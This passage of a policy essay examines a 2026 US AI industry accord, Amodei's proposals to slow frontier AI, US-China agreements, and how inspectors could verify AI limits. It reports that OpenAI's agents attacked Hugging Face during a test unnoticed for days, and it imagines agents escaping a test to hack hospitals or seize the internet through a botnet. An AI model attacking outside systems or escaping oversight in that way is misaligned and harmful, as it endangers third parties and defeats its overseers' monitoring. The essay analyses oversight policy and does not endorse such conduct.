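Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Supporters can also point out that companies can start on these measures within weeks, while a law might take years. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this.

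Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, drily summed up the accord's terms: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Critics called the accord "as dangerous as it is absurd", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

### Who would notice a broken promise?

The accord does address a real failure, since OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A team assigned to check whether monitoring works might have found out sooner. An outside auditor might also ask questions that busy engineers had stopped asking.

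But each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set a common testing method. One company's auditor could spend months trying to break its controls while another's only reads the manual, and both companies could say they had passed. Financial auditors also work for the companies they check, but they follow common rules and can lose their licences. Even so, Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars a year from it in consulting fees.

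The board committees have a similar weakness, because Zuckerberg, with 61% of the votes, can replace Meta's directors, including those who oversee the controls. The accord could help an honest chief executive find out what his models are doing. It offers much less protection against one who wants to use them to gain power, because he may be able to influence the internal team, the choice of auditor and the board.

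The Super Intelligence Force could provide some outside pressure, but its first task, in Trump's words, is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". An agency charged with helping an industry succeed has a reason to overlook that industry's faults. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

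The companies may also find it harder to refuse this government than the word "voluntary" suggests. By the time Amodei signed, the administration had tried to drive Anthropic out of military contracting and had taken its best models offline for almost three weeks. An independent regulator with published rules would impose stronger duties on companies and better protect them from officials who hold a grudge against them.

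### Amodei's call for slower progress

About two weeks before the accord, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

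Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how that behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for spending the extra time on research, but nobody knows whether two years would be enough.

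He proposed that companies give outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, the kind of access employees have. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, and that their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

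Elon Musk also endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping them from the public would leave much of the danger Amodei described unaddressed, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test rather than a public product, and the use of AI to build better AI happens inside the companies.

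Agreements among the companies raise a legal problem. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer and might pay more, and antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making such deals. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need the government's help. CNAS recommends that the government clarify when AI companies may work together on safety.

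Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't want Amodei to decide how fast AI development should go. When Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public. A speed limit usually benefits whichever company is ahead. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the limit, though it doesn't make Amodei insincere, since a slowdown could also reduce Anthropic's sales.

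By November, Amodei was asking Congress to legislate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower overall pace at the frontier. Amodei also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He still opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead and that companies can build AI safely.

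Critics doubt both Anthropic's safety standards and its strategy. Ackerman attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He says this permits smaller disasters, which is unfair because other laws would still apply to them. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a better objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei says Anthropic can raise safety standards more effectively if it leads the industry, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, other companies will match its speed without adopting adequate safety standards.

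### Washington and Beijing

Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a proposed slowdown and that Beijing called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop its companies from distilling American models, even during a slowdown. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan in which both sides slow down but only China is short of chips. Amodei wants to keep the limits so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake, as many American officials fear it would.

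The two governments had more success with a smaller agreement. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would advance the dialogue at the next summit, in Shenzhen in November. The dialogue's aims include preventing misunderstandings and sharing good ways to test advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

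According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is much broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Without a text, neither side can cite wording the other has broken, and the two governments may already understand "involved" differently.

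The incident channel may do more good, because it doesn't require either side to give anything up. Suppose American AI agents escape from a test and break into Chinese hospitals. Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether this was an attack by the US government, and a call from Washington could help prevent retaliation. But somebody in Washington would have to know what had happened. In the week before OpenAI understood that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American official could have sincerely denied any American involvement.

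### What inspectors would have to find out

An agreement to slow down needs much stronger evidence than a phone call can provide. Each side would want to know where the other's chips are, what they are being used for, what the resulting models can do, and whether the other side has any undisclosed projects.

Counting chips is the easiest part of an inspection. An advanced AI chip can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach the 10^25 operations in the Sanders and Casar bills, and a site with 100,000 would take about three days. An inspector who knows the number of chips can therefore work out the largest model a site could train in a given time, but not whether anyone has trained it.

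To find out, the inspector would need records of what the chips ran and a way to tell that nobody had altered them. A limit on AI research done by AI would be even harder to check. Chip usage can look the same whether people or AI systems plan the experiments, so the inspector would have to read internal messages, watch how researchers work and talk to them in private.

That is why Amodei wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. Even legal powers aren't always enough. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but failed to make it fix them in time.

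### Inspectors and spies

An inspector who can answer these questions has also learned much of what a spy would want to know. Linwei Ding used an engineer's ordinary access to steal Google's designs. An evaluator with similar access to a frontier developer could learn how it trains its models, and one who worked at two rivals could carry ideas between them. A company can reduce this risk through background checks, contracts and computers that don't let files leave the building.

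These precautions work reasonably well between American companies, because a court can punish an evaluator who breaks them. They would not reassure the Pentagon about a Chinese inspector at OpenAI, or Beijing about an American one at DeepSeek. Governments would also worry about sabotage, since an enemy could use a list of every large data centre to choose targets.

Arms control offers a partial solution, which is to let inspectors see only what they need. After a 1987 treaty banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and examined large shipments as they left. They could check for banned missiles without seeing how the factory made the permitted ones. Britain and Norway later worked on a device that would measure a nuclear warhead but show only a green or red light, so an inspector could confirm what the object was without learning its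 design.

A similar device in a data centre might report only whether a training run had passed an agreed limit. Both governments would have to trust the device, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. It would also miss progress from better methods rather than more computing. MIRI's researchers want limits on large data centres, which would require much less trust but couldn't show whether the AI systems inside a permitted data centre were designing their own successors.
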